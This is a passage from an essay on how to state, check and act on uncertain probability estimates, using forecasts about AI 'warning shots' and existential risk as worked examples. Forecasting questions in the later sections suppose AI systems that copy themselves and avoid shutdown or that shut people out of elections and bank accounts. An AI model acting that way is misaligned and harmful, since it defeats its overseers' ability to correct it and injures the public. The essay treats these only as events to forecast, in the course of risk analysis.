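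The doctor's guess does well because the other inputs are measurements and the formula is correct. The collider argument contained no measurements, and Bensinger's estimates don't either, so Alexander's example gives them little support. Numbers like these can still help people find mistakes. Yudkowsky accepted that putting feelings into numbers may show people that their beliefs contradict each other. Giving a number also makes disagreement easier. If a colleague says that an AI disaster "might help", you have little to discuss, but if they say 3%, you can ask why it isn't 20%.

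### Lewis's case for precise figures

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Gregory Lewis thinks it is a mistake to round an estimate or replace it with words, even if someone who came up with 12% in ten seconds would feel more honest saying "about 10%" or "pretty unlikely". If his best guess for the chance of a famine in South Sudan this year is 12%, a charity that plans around 10% will understate the risk by a sixth, and the error will carry over into anything it calculates from that figure. Words are worse, because people disagree about what "unlikely" means. Even "roughly 10%" leaves a reader unsure whether 30% is possible.

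Lewis would keep the 12% and add a statement of its resilience. He might say that he would expect his estimate to move by 6 percentage points with five more hours of work. Or he might say he is 95% sure that the median superforecaster would answer between 0% and 45%. Readers can then use the 12% in their calculations and judge from the added statement how firmly to hold it.

Bensinger's figures show how much information rounding can lose. The 6%, 10% and 12% all become 10% when rounded to the nearest 10%. An early warning shot, a late one and any warning shot at all would then be equally likely, which is possible only if early and late ones never occur without each other. The 3% chance that a warning shot makes things a lot better would become zero.

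One objection to Lewis is that the difference between 10% and 12% is too small to matter. He replies that if a decision depends on that difference, the estimate needs more work, and if there is no time for that, the planner should still use the better guess. He also thinks some numbers aren't worth refining. For example, a person going into town can say they'll be back in a quarter of an hour.

### How much accuracy rounding loses

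Friedman and colleagues used data from the Good Judgment Project to test another objection, that the extra digit is noise and rounding it away loses nothing. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 percentage forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would set off a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a broad category and measured how much the Brier score got worse. With three categories, for low, medium and high confidence, every forecast in the top third became 83.3%. The table gives the increase in error on the median question.

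| Forecasters | Seven categories (US intelligence wording, 2015) | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

All the groups lost accuracy, and the best forecasters lost the most, though their losses look large in percentage terms partly because their original errors were so small. Education and mathematical ability made little difference to how finely people of similar forecasting skill could usefully divide the scale, but an hour of training in probability helped.

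This is good evidence against vague words, but weaker evidence for saying 12% instead of 10%. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about eleven categories, each about nine points wide. Lewis argues that rounding can reduce accuracy even when the loss is too small to detect, since someone who can't reliably tell 42% from 43% may still lean the right way more than half the time. He is probably right, but a loss that small won't matter for most purposes.

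The results may not apply to existential risk, because people made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and no forecasts looked several years ahead. The evidence on low probabilities is also mixed. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision improved accuracy especially for very rare events, which is consistent with the superforecasters' results. Their error on the median question rose by 32% when the researchers rounded their forecasts of 14% or less. For forecasters as a whole, the same rounding reduced error by 0.5% on the median question and increased it by 3.4% on the average question. All three of Bensinger's timing estimates are 14% or less, and nobody knows whether Bensinger forecasts AI disasters like a superforecaster or like forecasters in general.

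The Brier score also barely reflects some differences that matter a great deal here. The 2022 tournament's two medians for human extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, would both fall in the lowest of the seven intelligence categories, and grouping them this way would add almost nothing to the squared error. But the expected number of deaths is about eight times higher at 3% than at 0.38%. For very small probabilities, then, the best reason to be precise is that someone will multiply the estimate by a very large number.

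### How readers treat a precise figure

Some readers of Lewis's essay worried about how his advice would work outside forecasting circles. One thought that a man in a pub who heard "12.4%" would take the speaker for an expert, even if the speaker knew nothing about Sudan, and would be less impressed by "10%". Lewis replied that people will anchor on whatever number they hear, so it might as well be the more accurate one. The speaker can also say "roughly 12%" and explain how much the estimate might change. He conceded that some listeners will ignore this caveat, and that "roughly 10%" may give them a truer impression.

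Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested a similar worry raised by critics, that numbers make weak judgements look rigorous and encourage rash decisions. In experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online, participants who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who read verbal ones, and more willing to gather information first. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if they were among the least accurate. The experiments compared numbers with words, so they don't show whether 12.4% sounds more expert than 10%. They suggest that authors should worry about how numbers affect their own judgement as well as their readers'.

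Anchoring affects informed readers too. Ord warned that his estimates showed only the right order of magnitude and could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA suspected that even this was too confident, and worried that people would anchor on the estimates. MichaelA also admitted to having moved a good way towards Ord's views simply by learning them. A team can limit anchoring by having everyone write down an estimate before anyone sees a published one.

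People often leave out the caveats when they quote a figure. Ord put the factor of three in the caption of his table, and Bensinger called the probabilities unreliable just before listing them, so anyone who copies only the numbers omits both warnings. A caveat is more likely to be quoted if it is in the same sentence as the figure. It should also be short because, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff points out in *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology), an expert who is too hesitant may lose out to people who overstate their case.

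### Three parts of confidence

"Low confidence" can mean several things, which makes it hard to say how far an estimate might move. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, divide confidence into three parts. The reliability of the evidence is how far the estimate rests on facts about the case rather than the analyst's starting assumptions. A doctor might call a disease unlikely because it is rare or because many tests have found no sign of it, but only the second judgement rests on reliable evidence about this patient. The range of reasonable opinion is how much well-informed people could disagree. It can be wide even when the evidence is good, as when climate scientists run detailed models and get different answers. Responsiveness to new information is how far the estimate could move with the time and money available. It is the opposite of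 resilience, except that it counts only information that could be gathered within those limits, so an estimate that would take a ten-year study to change is firm enough for a decision due on Friday.

Responsiveness is the part that matters most for timing. In autumn 2010, intelligence officials told President Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and Obama asked them to find out more. By the following spring they had run out of ways to do so, and the people inside might leave at any time. Estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there still ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%, but Obama ordered a raid. In 2007, by contrast, analysts were virtually certain that a reactor in Syria was military, but President Bush decided not to bomb it. The reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, and the analysts could keep studying it. They also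 had no direct evidence of the rest of a weapons programme, which made a pre-emptive strike hard to justify.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that a range like the one for Abbottabad can always be condensed into a single figure. A single figure is convenient once the research is over, but the disagreement between estimators can also be informative. The head of the bin Laden team said 95%, and the CIA's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%. When Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that the team had recently been successful, while he remembered how circumstantial evidence had misled analysts about Iraq's weapons.

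People seem to grasp these distinctions without training. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 officials at the US National War College three imaginary decisions, including whether to raid a compound that had a 60% or 75% chance of holding hostages. They randomly varied what the analysts said about each part of confidence. On a seven-point scale, average support for gathering more information was 4.3 when the analysts largely agreed and didn't expect their estimate to change, and 5.0 when they disagreed but still didn't expect it to change. When the analysts thought the estimate could change, support was between 5.2 and 5.3 whether they agreed or not. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online rated their own political forecasts on all three parts, and gave the same rating to all three only 17% of the time.

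Two forecasts of 10% can call for different actions. Suppose a planner has one forecast that parliament will pass an AI bill this session and another that a particular company will have a serious AI accident this year, each with a probability of 10%. The first comes from decades of records on similar bills, colleagues agree with it, and no more information will arrive before work has to begin. The second is one person's guess, colleagues' estimates run from 1% to 40%, and the company will publish its safety records next month. The planner should decide now whether to prepare for the bill, but wait for the safety records before deciding whether to prepare for an accident, unless that preparation is urgent.

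The planner should also record the evidence behind each figure, so that anyone reading the new safety records can tell whether they contain anything the estimate left out. Bensinger's comment, for example, gives almost no reasons for putting the chance of a warning shot at 12%, though it gives many for expecting people to react badly to one.

### Checking and rewriting Bensinger's estimate

Bensinger puts the chance of an early warning shot at 6%, of a late one at 10%, and of at least one of the two at 12%. These figures are consistent only if the chance of both is 4%, which leaves 2% for an early one alone and 6% for a late one alone. The chance of at least one could have been as low as 10%, if a late warning shot followed every early one, or as high as 16%, if the two never happened in the same future. A figure outside that range, such as 9% or 20%, would have meant that at least one of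 the three estimates was wrong.

The breakdown also makes the estimate easier to question. If early and late warning shots were independent, the chance of both would be 6% × 10%, or 0.6%, and the total would be 15.4%. Bensinger's figures make both almost seven times as likely as they would be if independent. Someone who keeps the 6% and the 10% but expects an early disaster to bring in rules that prevent a second should put the chance of both below 0.6% and the total above 15.4%. The check can't show whether the figures are accurate, since 30%, 50% and 60% would pass it too.

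The table below restates the estimate in the recommended form. Everything in the last column is invented.

| Part | From Bensinger's comment | Illustrative addition |
|---|---|---|
| Event | People widely perceive AI to have caused destruction about as sudden as 11 September and at least a tenth as shocking, tragic and deadly | At least 300 people die within a week, and a month later most American adults tell pollsters that AI was to blame |
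| Deadline | The moment when AGI destroys or saves the world | None, since a calendar date would need a new estimate |
| Best guess | 12% (6% early and 10% late, which implies 4% for both) | None |
| Expected movement | "Unstable" | After a week of research, a two-in-three chance of ending up near 5% and a one-in-three chance of ending up near 26% |
| Range of opinion | Others at MIRI would give totally different numbers | Informed colleagues would say anything from 3% to 60% |
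| Evidence | Little that bears on the 12% itself | A list of past industrial accidents, with deaths and public reactions |

Bensinger might give a different probability for the more precisely defined event. The two figures for expected movement average 12%, as they must when 12% is the best guess. A one-sentence version could be "12% before AGI, though a week's work could easily make it 5% or 26%."

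## Testing whether the decision depends on the number

An unreliable estimate can still be good enough for a particular choice. Suppose a driver can buy a $4 parking ticket or risk a $60 fine. The ticket is worth buying if the chance of an inspector coming is above 4/60, or about 6.7%. This is the break-even value, the value of an uncertain quantity at which two options are equally good. The driver's best guess is 10%. If anything from 8% to 40% seems plausible, the guess is poor, but buying the ticket is the better choice at every value in the range. If the range starts at 2%, the driver can't be sure that buying is right.

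To test whether a decision depends on an uncertain quantity, a planner can list the options and find the quantity's break-even value, the point at which the best option changes, while holding the other quantities at their best guesses. They can repeat this for each uncertain quantity. If the plausible range doesn't cross the break-even value, the uncertainty doesn't affect this choice, and the team can stop arguing about the number. Otherwise, they need better information or a rule for choosing without it.

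The result applies only to the choice in question. In a town where the fine is $20, the break-even value is 20%, which falls inside the range of 8% to 40%, so the range no longer determines the better choice. A new option can also change the answer. If there is free parking two streets away, the driver should compare the ticket with the walk, and the chance of an inspector may not matter.

The test also depends on an honest range. Nearly every decision will appear to depend on the number if the range runs from 0 to 100%, and almost none will if it extends only one percentage point either side of the estimate. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes one way to set the ends of the range. The lower end, called Belief, is how far the evidence positively supports an outcome. The upper end, called Plausibility, is how far the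 evidence leaves the outcome possible. If one side of a die has a star, two sides don't, and the other three are hidden, the Belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6. For AI warning shots, the evidence supports little and rules out little, so this range would be very wide. A planner may do better to collect estimates from informed colleagues and drop any that nobody can defend.

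### Whether a warning shot would be good news

Bensinger put the chance that a warning shot would do harm at 12% and the chance that it would help at 3%. If a bad warning shot would reduce the chance of success from 1% to zero, a good one would have to raise it by four percentage points to break even. Bensinger described the size of the improvement only in words.

Some of Bensinger's other guesses allow a rough estimate of the gain from a helpful warning shot. Such a warning shot might slow AI development by five years, and ten extra years would double the chance of success in a more hopeful world where alignment research had gone very well. If each five years multiplies the chance by the same factor, that factor is the square root of 2, which would raise 1% to about 1.4%. That gain of 0.4 percentage points is a tenth of the break-even value. Bensinger also expected even a helpful warning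 shot to bring "modest improvements". On these guesses, a warning shot is bad news in expectation. But they are a weak basis for the estimate, because the doubling applied to the more hopeful world and the calculation leaves out any benefit from more open discussion of the danger.

The size of the loss is uncertain too, since "a lot worse" needn't mean losing the whole percentage point. Suppose "a lot" means the same factor, k, in both directions. A good warning shot then raises the chance from 1% to k%, and a bad one lowers it to (1/k)%. The gain is k − 1 points and the loss is 1 − 1/k points, so the gain is k times the loss. With four-to-one odds of harm, the break-even factor is 4. At that factor, a 12% probability of losing 0.75 points balances a 3% probability of gaining 3 points, since 0.12 × 0.75 = 0.03 × 3.

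People who start from different levels of optimism can disagree about warning shots even if they accept the same odds. If bad warning shots are four times as likely as good ones, and a bad one removes all chance of success, then for someone who starts at 30%, a bad one lowers the chance by 30 percentage points. A good one would have to raise it by 120 points to balance this, which is impossible. Breaking even is possible only when the starting chance is 20% or less.

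A planner can't use any of this to decide what to do, because planners don't choose whether a warning shot happens. Preparing for one may be worthwhile even if a warning shot would be bad news, since good preparation might reduce the 12% as well as raise the 3%. The calculation is still useful for questioning Bensinger, because it shows that people should ask how much better "a lot better" is before asking whether the 3% should be 4%.

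### A chain of four guesses

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) argued that the response to COVID-19 was a practice run for AI, and that governments had failed it. After a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people, they still hadn't banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though few people stood to benefit much from it. The economic interests in favour of rushing ahead with AI are far stronger.

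A forecaster replying to Soares tried to estimate the chance that warning shots would turn a future heading for doom into a flourishing one. The forecaster split this into four steps and made a quick guess for each. The table's last column shows how the final result changes when one step's probability varies across its range and the others stay at the forecaster's guesses. The 12% is Bensinger's, and the other ends of the ranges are invented for illustration.

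| Step | Guess | Range | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one warning shot happens | 75% | 12% to 90% | 0.11% to 0.79% |
| People working on AI risk have a good plan for it | 50% | 20% to 80% | 0.26% to 1.05% |
| They have enough influence to get the plan carried out | 35% | 10% to 60% | 0.19% to 1.13% |
| The plan tips the outcome from doom to flourishing | 5% | 0.5% to 20% | 0.07% to 2.6% |

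Multiplying the four guesses gives 0.66%, which the forecaster considered quite high for a problem as hard as AI risk. Replacing the 75% with Bensinger's 12% gives about 0.1%. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests this kind of substitution, in which one person puts their own probabilities into another's breakdown of a problem. But Bensinger and the forecaster may have had different events in mind. The forecaster set no threshold for deaths and thought an event could be useful if it frightened people about AI, even if it didn't resemble what researchers fear most.

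Varying the last step across its range changes the result most, by a factor of 40, compared with 7.5 for the first. Because the steps are multiplied together, the effect of each one depends on the ratio between the top and bottom of its range. A guess of 75% can rise by at most a third, while a guess of 5% could in principle rise twentyfold. A team that spends its meetings arguing about whether a warning shot will happen may therefore be neglecting the larger uncertainty about how much good a plan could do.

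Past events help somewhat with the third step. One reader reminded Soares that governments had acted strongly after the attacks of 11 September, dealt with the Y2K computer bug and begun tracking asteroids. Another, who was in Britain during the pandemic, had found it easy to influence policy. But Congress dropped $30 billion of pandemic preparation from a spending bill. For the second step, *Preparing for a warning shot* describes preparation for warning shots as neglected. That is a reason to lower the 50%, though it also suggests that a little work might raise it. No past event shows how often a good plan would save a world that was otherwise doomed.

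The 0.66% covers everything that anyone might do with a warning shot, so a planner should not treat it as the value of their own work. Suppose that a year of drafting raises the chance of a good plan from 50% to 51%. This adds about 0.013 percentage points to the chance of a good future if a warning shot is 75% likely, and 0.002 points if it is 12% likely. If another project would add 0.005 points for the same effort, the break-even probability of a warning shot is about 29%. The 75% and 12% estimates fall on opposite sides of 29%, so the choice between these projects does depend on the number.

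### How long chains mislead

Multiplying the four guesses is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The forecaster's second and third guesses don't obviously do this. Suppose the AI safety movement is equally likely to become strong or stay weak. If it is strong, it has an 80% chance of a good plan and a 60% chance of enough influence. If it is weak, the chances are 20% and 10%. The averages are still 50% and 35%, whose product is 17.5%. But the chance of having both is 25%, the average of 48% and 2%. Using 25% instead of 17.5% raises the final result from 0.66% to 0.94%.

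Dependence can also lower the result. The forecaster noted that the best plans might be drastic and therefore need more influence. If so, having an excellent plan makes it less likely that the movement can carry it out.

A chain also describes only one route to the outcome. One reader of Soares's post suggested that a warning shot might persuade the leading AI companies to slow down without any change in government policy. Suppose that when nobody carries out a good plan, a warning shot still has a 1% chance of tipping the outcome. This adds 0.75 × 0.825 × 1%, or about 0.62%, and nearly doubles the total. The forecaster also considered only futures heading for doom, which a warning shot can't make worse. A full estimate would subtract the chance that a panicky reaction spoils a future that was going well.

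Long lists of conditions make these problems worse. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight conditions for a warning shot to bring about an effective response. For example, it must come early enough, and people must blame AI for it and turn against AI development instead of wanting more of it. The post uses rough grades of pass, uncertain and fail, and doesn't multiply probabilities. Someone who gave each condition a 90% chance and multiplied would get 43%. At 70% each they would get 6%, and at 50% each, 0.4%. Because temperament can affect all eight estimates, being slightly more pessimistic can change the result more than what the person knows about AI.

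The conditions aren't independent either. According to the post, a severe pandemic would probably be shocking, sudden and surprising at once, but difficult to trace to AI. Even if people did blame AI, they might want more of it to help develop treatments. A planner would learn more by considering one kind of disaster at a time than by giving each condition a general probability.

Uncertainty about the separate steps also affects how the product is distributed. Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that it shifts estimates of AI risk towards the low end, because a single low step is enough to make the whole product low. The same happens with the forecaster's chain. Suppose each of the last three guesses is independently equally likely to be three times too high or to need raising by two-thirds. The average result is still 0.66%, but in seven cases out of eight the result is below that, and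 in the eighth it is about 3%. A planner who must choose now should use the average, but one who can first find out which case applies might avoid a lot of wasted work.

### What it is worth paying to find out

The value of information is how much better a planner expects to do by learning something before choosing. If no possible finding would change the choice, the value is zero.

Suppose a team is deciding whether to prepare an emergency package with a draft law and a list of experts to call. The package would be worth 40 weeks of the team's ordinary work if a warning shot happens, and nothing otherwise. The team's best guess is that the chance of a warning shot is 12%. As in the illustration for Bensinger's estimate, a week of research has a two-in-three chance of lowering that estimate to 5% and a one-in-three chance of raising it to 26%.

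If the package takes six weeks to prepare, the break-even probability is 6/40, or 15%, so without research the team wouldn't prepare it. If research raises the estimate to 26%, the package has an expected value of 10.4 weeks, which is 4.4 more than it takes to prepare. If research lowers the estimate to 5%, the team still wouldn't prepare it. The research is therefore worth a third of 4.4 weeks, or about 1.5 weeks. It takes one week, so it is barely worth doing.

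| Time to prepare the package | Break-even probability | Choice without research | Value of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.5% | Prepare | 0 |
| 4 weeks | 10% | Prepare | 1.3 weeks |
| 6 weeks | 15% | Don't prepare | 1.5 weeks |
| 12 weeks | 30% | Don't prepare | 0 |

The team would learn the same amount about AI from the research in all four rows. But in the first and last rows, the research would not change this decision, because 5% and 26% are on the same side of the break-even value.

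The team can also calculate the most time that research on this question could gain them. If they knew for certain whether a warning shot would happen, there would be a 12% chance that the answer was yes, in which case they would gain 40 − 6 = 34 weeks. The average gain is 4.1 weeks, so a two-month study of the probability would take more time than it could gain unless other decisions also depend on it.

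A wide range doesn't by itself make a number worth researching. The last step in the forecaster's chain had the widest range, but if no study could narrow it before the team has to act, studying the third step may be more useful because there are past cases to examine.

### Searching for questions that would change people's minds

Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute looked for near-term events that would greatly change people's estimates of the risk from AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* brought together 22 people for eight weeks in 2023. Eleven were AI experts who were concerned about the risk, and eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read, argued and proposed questions that would mostly have answers by 2030. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

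The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they stayed so far apart. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

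One of the best questions they found was whether an independent evaluator would report that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the expected effect of learning the answer was to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The institute suggested that no single question was likely to do much better, because if one existed, the two sides would already disagree less. But people can disagree because of a single question that hasn't been answered yet. If two friends disagree about whether a picnic will go ahead only because one expects rain, the morning's weather will settle it. The small effect suggests instead that these groups disagree about much more than the events of the next few years.

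*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post on LessWrong, gives more figures from the study. A finding that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%. A series of worsening warning shots that together killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise it only from 0.10% to 0.25%. The concerned group's estimate would fall after the same series, apparently because they expected people to respond.

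The institute also gave an example of an unusually informative question. A sceptic starts with an estimate of 1% and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the answer is yes. A yes would raise the estimate to 3.37%, and a no would lower it to 0.41%. Whether the answer changes a decision depends on the break-even value. One sceptic in the study thought that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying, because both were "too damn high". If that person's break-even value were 2%, a yes would change what they wanted governments to do, but if it were 0.3%, neither answer would.

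The second study took more care in finding its questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change it substantially. The researchers turned these into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters gave each question about a minute's thought, and the researchers used their answers, along with ratings from colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven concerned experts each answered a random selection from the list, so only four to six experts answered each question.

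The researchers scored each question by how much its answer would be expected to change a person's estimate of the probability of extinction, as a percentage of what that person would learn from being told whether extinction happens. They call this score "value of information", but it measures a change in belief and doesn't account for any decision. On this measure, superforecasters found the new questions for 2030 about nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites.

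Both groups' top question for 2030 was about a warning shot in which AI systems shut many people out of ordinary life. Examples included freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or keeping at least 5% of its voting-age citizens out of a national election. The experts gave this a 37% chance and thought it would multiply the risk of extinction by 1.9 on average, raising their average estimate from 17% to about 32%. The superforecasters gave it a 16% chance and thought it would multiply the risk by 13.

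A single superforecaster produced nearly all of that thirteenfold increase. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance, but would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. On average, the other seven would hardly have changed theirs. The question scored 25% of the maximum for this person and 3.55% for the group, so the other seven averaged about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues kept the answer because an outlier in a small group may represent a real body of opinion, but they found no statistically significant differences between the questions' scores. A planner shouldn't choose what to monitor from this ranking alone.

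The experts' 1.9 also isn't evidence that warning shots do harm. A house is more likely to burn down if its smoke alarm is going off, because the alarm is a sign of fire, but the alarm itself makes the house safer. Likewise, a warning shot could be a sign that AI is more dangerous than people thought and also prompt them to do something about it. McCaslin and colleagues didn't ask their interviewees to separate what a warning shot reveals from what it changes, so the 1.9 combines them. Someone can use the combined figure to decide how closely to watch for AI disasters, but deciding how to respond to one requires an estimate of what the response would change.

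## Choosing a decision rule when the number matters

Sometimes the plausible range includes the break-even value, and the planner has to choose before anyone can narrow the range. Suppose a team can spend three months preparing for a warning shot. The preparation is worth ten months of the team's ordinary work if a warning shot happens, and nothing otherwise. The team's best guess is a 40% chance, but the estimates it takes seriously range from Bensinger's 12% to the forecaster's 75%.

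If the probability is p, the expected value of preparing is 10p − 3 months, and the value of not preparing is zero whatever p is. Preparing is worth +1 month at the best guess of 40%, −1.8 months at 12% and +4.5 months at 75%, and it breaks even at 30%. Two people who accept these numbers can still disagree about whether to prepare if they use different decision rules.

### Maximising expected value at the best guess

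The simplest rule is to calculate each option's expected value using the best-guess probability and choose the option with the highest value. At 40%, preparing is worth +1, so the team should prepare. The philosopher John Broome recommends this approach for climate policy, where the evidence also doesn't settle the probabilities. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) quotes his advice to keep expected value theory and "do your best with probabilities and values".

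When the team must make a choice once and now, this rule needs only a single probability, not the width of the range around it. Suppose the team arrived at 40% by giving a 5/9 chance that 12% is the right figure and a 4/9 chance that 75% is. The expected value of preparing is then 5/9 × (−1.8) + 4/9 × 4.5 = +1, the same as if they were sure of the 40%. Any other spread that averages 40% gives the same answer, because expected value rises in a straight line with p.

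Resilience still matters if the team can wait. If they could first find out which figure is right, they would prepare only if it was 75%, and their expected gain would be 4/9 × 4.5, or 2 months. They should therefore wait if the delay loses them less than a month.

Many people feel that doubt about a probability should affect decisions even when no more can be learned. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, describes a doctor with two patients, each of whom has a 2/3 chance of a disease that calls for an invasive treatment. All the tests support this figure for one patient, but for the other the evidence is contradictory and 2/3 is only a best guess. Under the best-guess rule, both patients get the same treatment. Hill thinks it could be reasonable to be more cautious with the second. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* similarly objects that the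 rule treats well-supported and poorly supported probabilities alike.

A defender of the rule can reply that the second patient seems different because a real doctor would order more tests. If no more tests are possible and the doctor must decide today, the case for treating the patients differently is much weaker.

### Shrinking the estimate first

The best-guess rule is more likely to mislead a planner who compares many options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Every estimate contains some error, and the highest one is likely to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased.

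The EA Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration. Three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten such options, the average disappointment would be about 1.54. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are far apart, because errors are then less likely to change which option ranks first. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, replaced the original figures for this effect but found the same pattern.

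The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the planner would have expected before seeing the estimate. Holden Karnofsky defended this approach in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by GiveWell, a charity evaluator he co-founded. He was replying to people who multiplied several rough guesses together and gave money to whichever charity came out highest. In one of his examples, a person could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but wildly guesses that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. If they took the guess literally, they would let the child drown.

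Another example is a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. The website BeerAdvocate adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average of 3.66. If a restaurant site did the same with the same numbers, the new restaurant would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13, or about 3.97, and the older one would score about 4.70.

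For estimates that don't come from reviews, Karnofsky uses bell curves. If the prior has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, and the estimate's error has a standard deviation of e, then

adjusted value = estimate × s² / (s² + e²).

If s is 1 and e is 3, an estimate of 10 shrinks to 10 × 1/(1 + 9), or 1. A rival option has the same s but an e of 1, so its estimate of 3 shrinks to 3 × 1/(1 + 1), or 1.5. The rival is the better choice, even though its original estimate was lower.

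Karnofsky also applies the formula to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if refused. If someone estimates the value of paying as X, and the error is also X, then with s = 1 the adjusted value is X / (X² + 1). An X of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and an X of 100 to about 0.01, so bigger threats count for less. This result depends on the bell-curve prior, under which extremely valuable actions are almost impossible. A prior that allows for rare actions thousands of times better than usual could discount large claims much less.

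Choosing the prior is the main difficulty. BeerAdvocate gives no formal reason for using ten imaginary reviews, and Karnofsky believed that its rankings had changed dramatically when it changed that number. For a charity, it isn't clear whether the prior should come from similar charities, all charities or all attempts to do good. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by a statistician who published a related paper a year after Smith and Winkler's, notes that both papers used hierarchical models. In such a model, the analyst uses the whole group of options to estimate how much true values vary. This could work well for fifty similar charities, but there is no such group for AI warning shots.

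The team in the example might remember that people have often urged them to prepare for dramatic events, and that only about 10% of those events happened. If they give this 10% and their colleagues' 40% equal weight, their estimate becomes 25%. Preparing is then worth −0.5, so they shouldn't do it. Preparing would be justified only if they gave the 40% more than two-thirds of the weight.

They should shrink an estimate toward the prior only once. If they arrived at 40% after considering everything, including how rarely dramatic predictions come true, that figure already includes the prior. Shrinking is for raw estimates, such as a colleague's figure or a model's output.

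### The curse and existential-risk estimates

An argument on the EA Forum applies the optimizer's curse to existential risk. A hypothetical researcher estimates the chance of extinction from each of 100 threats and ranks them. Each estimate has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 100 of the truth, an assumption based on how widely experts' answers vary. The true probabilities are assumed to follow a power law, so most are tiny and a few are much larger. In simulations, the researcher typically overestimated the top-ranked threat by a factor of more than 50,000. The overestimate was still at least tenfold under most of the other assumptions tested.

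The weakest premise is the power law, as the author acknowledges. The sizes of earthquakes, wars and floods roughly follow power laws, but each of those laws covers only one kind of event. The argument depends on a pattern that holds across different kinds of threat, such as asteroids and AI, and nobody has data on that.

The assumed power law also nearly rules out a 1% risk from AI before a researcher looks at any evidence about AI. In the main version, the smallest threats have a 1 in 10 million chance of causing extinction, and the share of threats above any level is inversely proportional to that level. Only one threat in 100,000 then reaches 1%, so there is about a 0.1% chance that any of the 100 threats does. Anyone who identified their top threat by ranking very rough estimates should still lower that threat's estimate, but the 50,000 figure is no guide to how much.

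### Keeping the whole range

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to settle on one number when the evidence doesn't support one. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrates their view with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary. On this view, a reasonable person would instead have an imprecise probability, which is a set or range of probabilities.

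A planner needs a rule for making a decision from a range of probabilities. Under the worst-case rule, the planner finds each option's lowest expected value across the range and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. Preparing could be worth as little as −1.8 and not preparing is worth zero, so the team wouldn't prepare.

In a 1982 paper on unreliable probabilities, which both Elga and Hill discuss, Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed ranking the probabilities by reliability and applying the worst-case rule only to those that are reliable enough. If the team discarded every probability below 35%, the lowest value of preparing would be +0.5, so they would prepare. If they discarded only those below 25%, it would be −0.5, so they wouldn't.

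The worst-case rule can favor preparing, although people often think of it as a reason to do less. Its recommendation depends on what happens to a team that does nothing. So far, we have assumed that an unprepared team loses nothing from a warning shot. Suppose instead that it loses ten months of work, and that preparing would prevent this loss. Preparing takes three months in every case. Not preparing leads to an expected loss of 10p months, which is 7.5 months at the top of the range, so under the worst-case rule the team should prepare. However, the expected advantage of preparing is still 10p − 3 months at every probability.

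Mogensen and Thorstad object that the worst-case rule gives extreme probabilities too much influence. If nineteen colleagues say 60% and one says 12%, a team that keeps all twenty estimates will act on the 12%.

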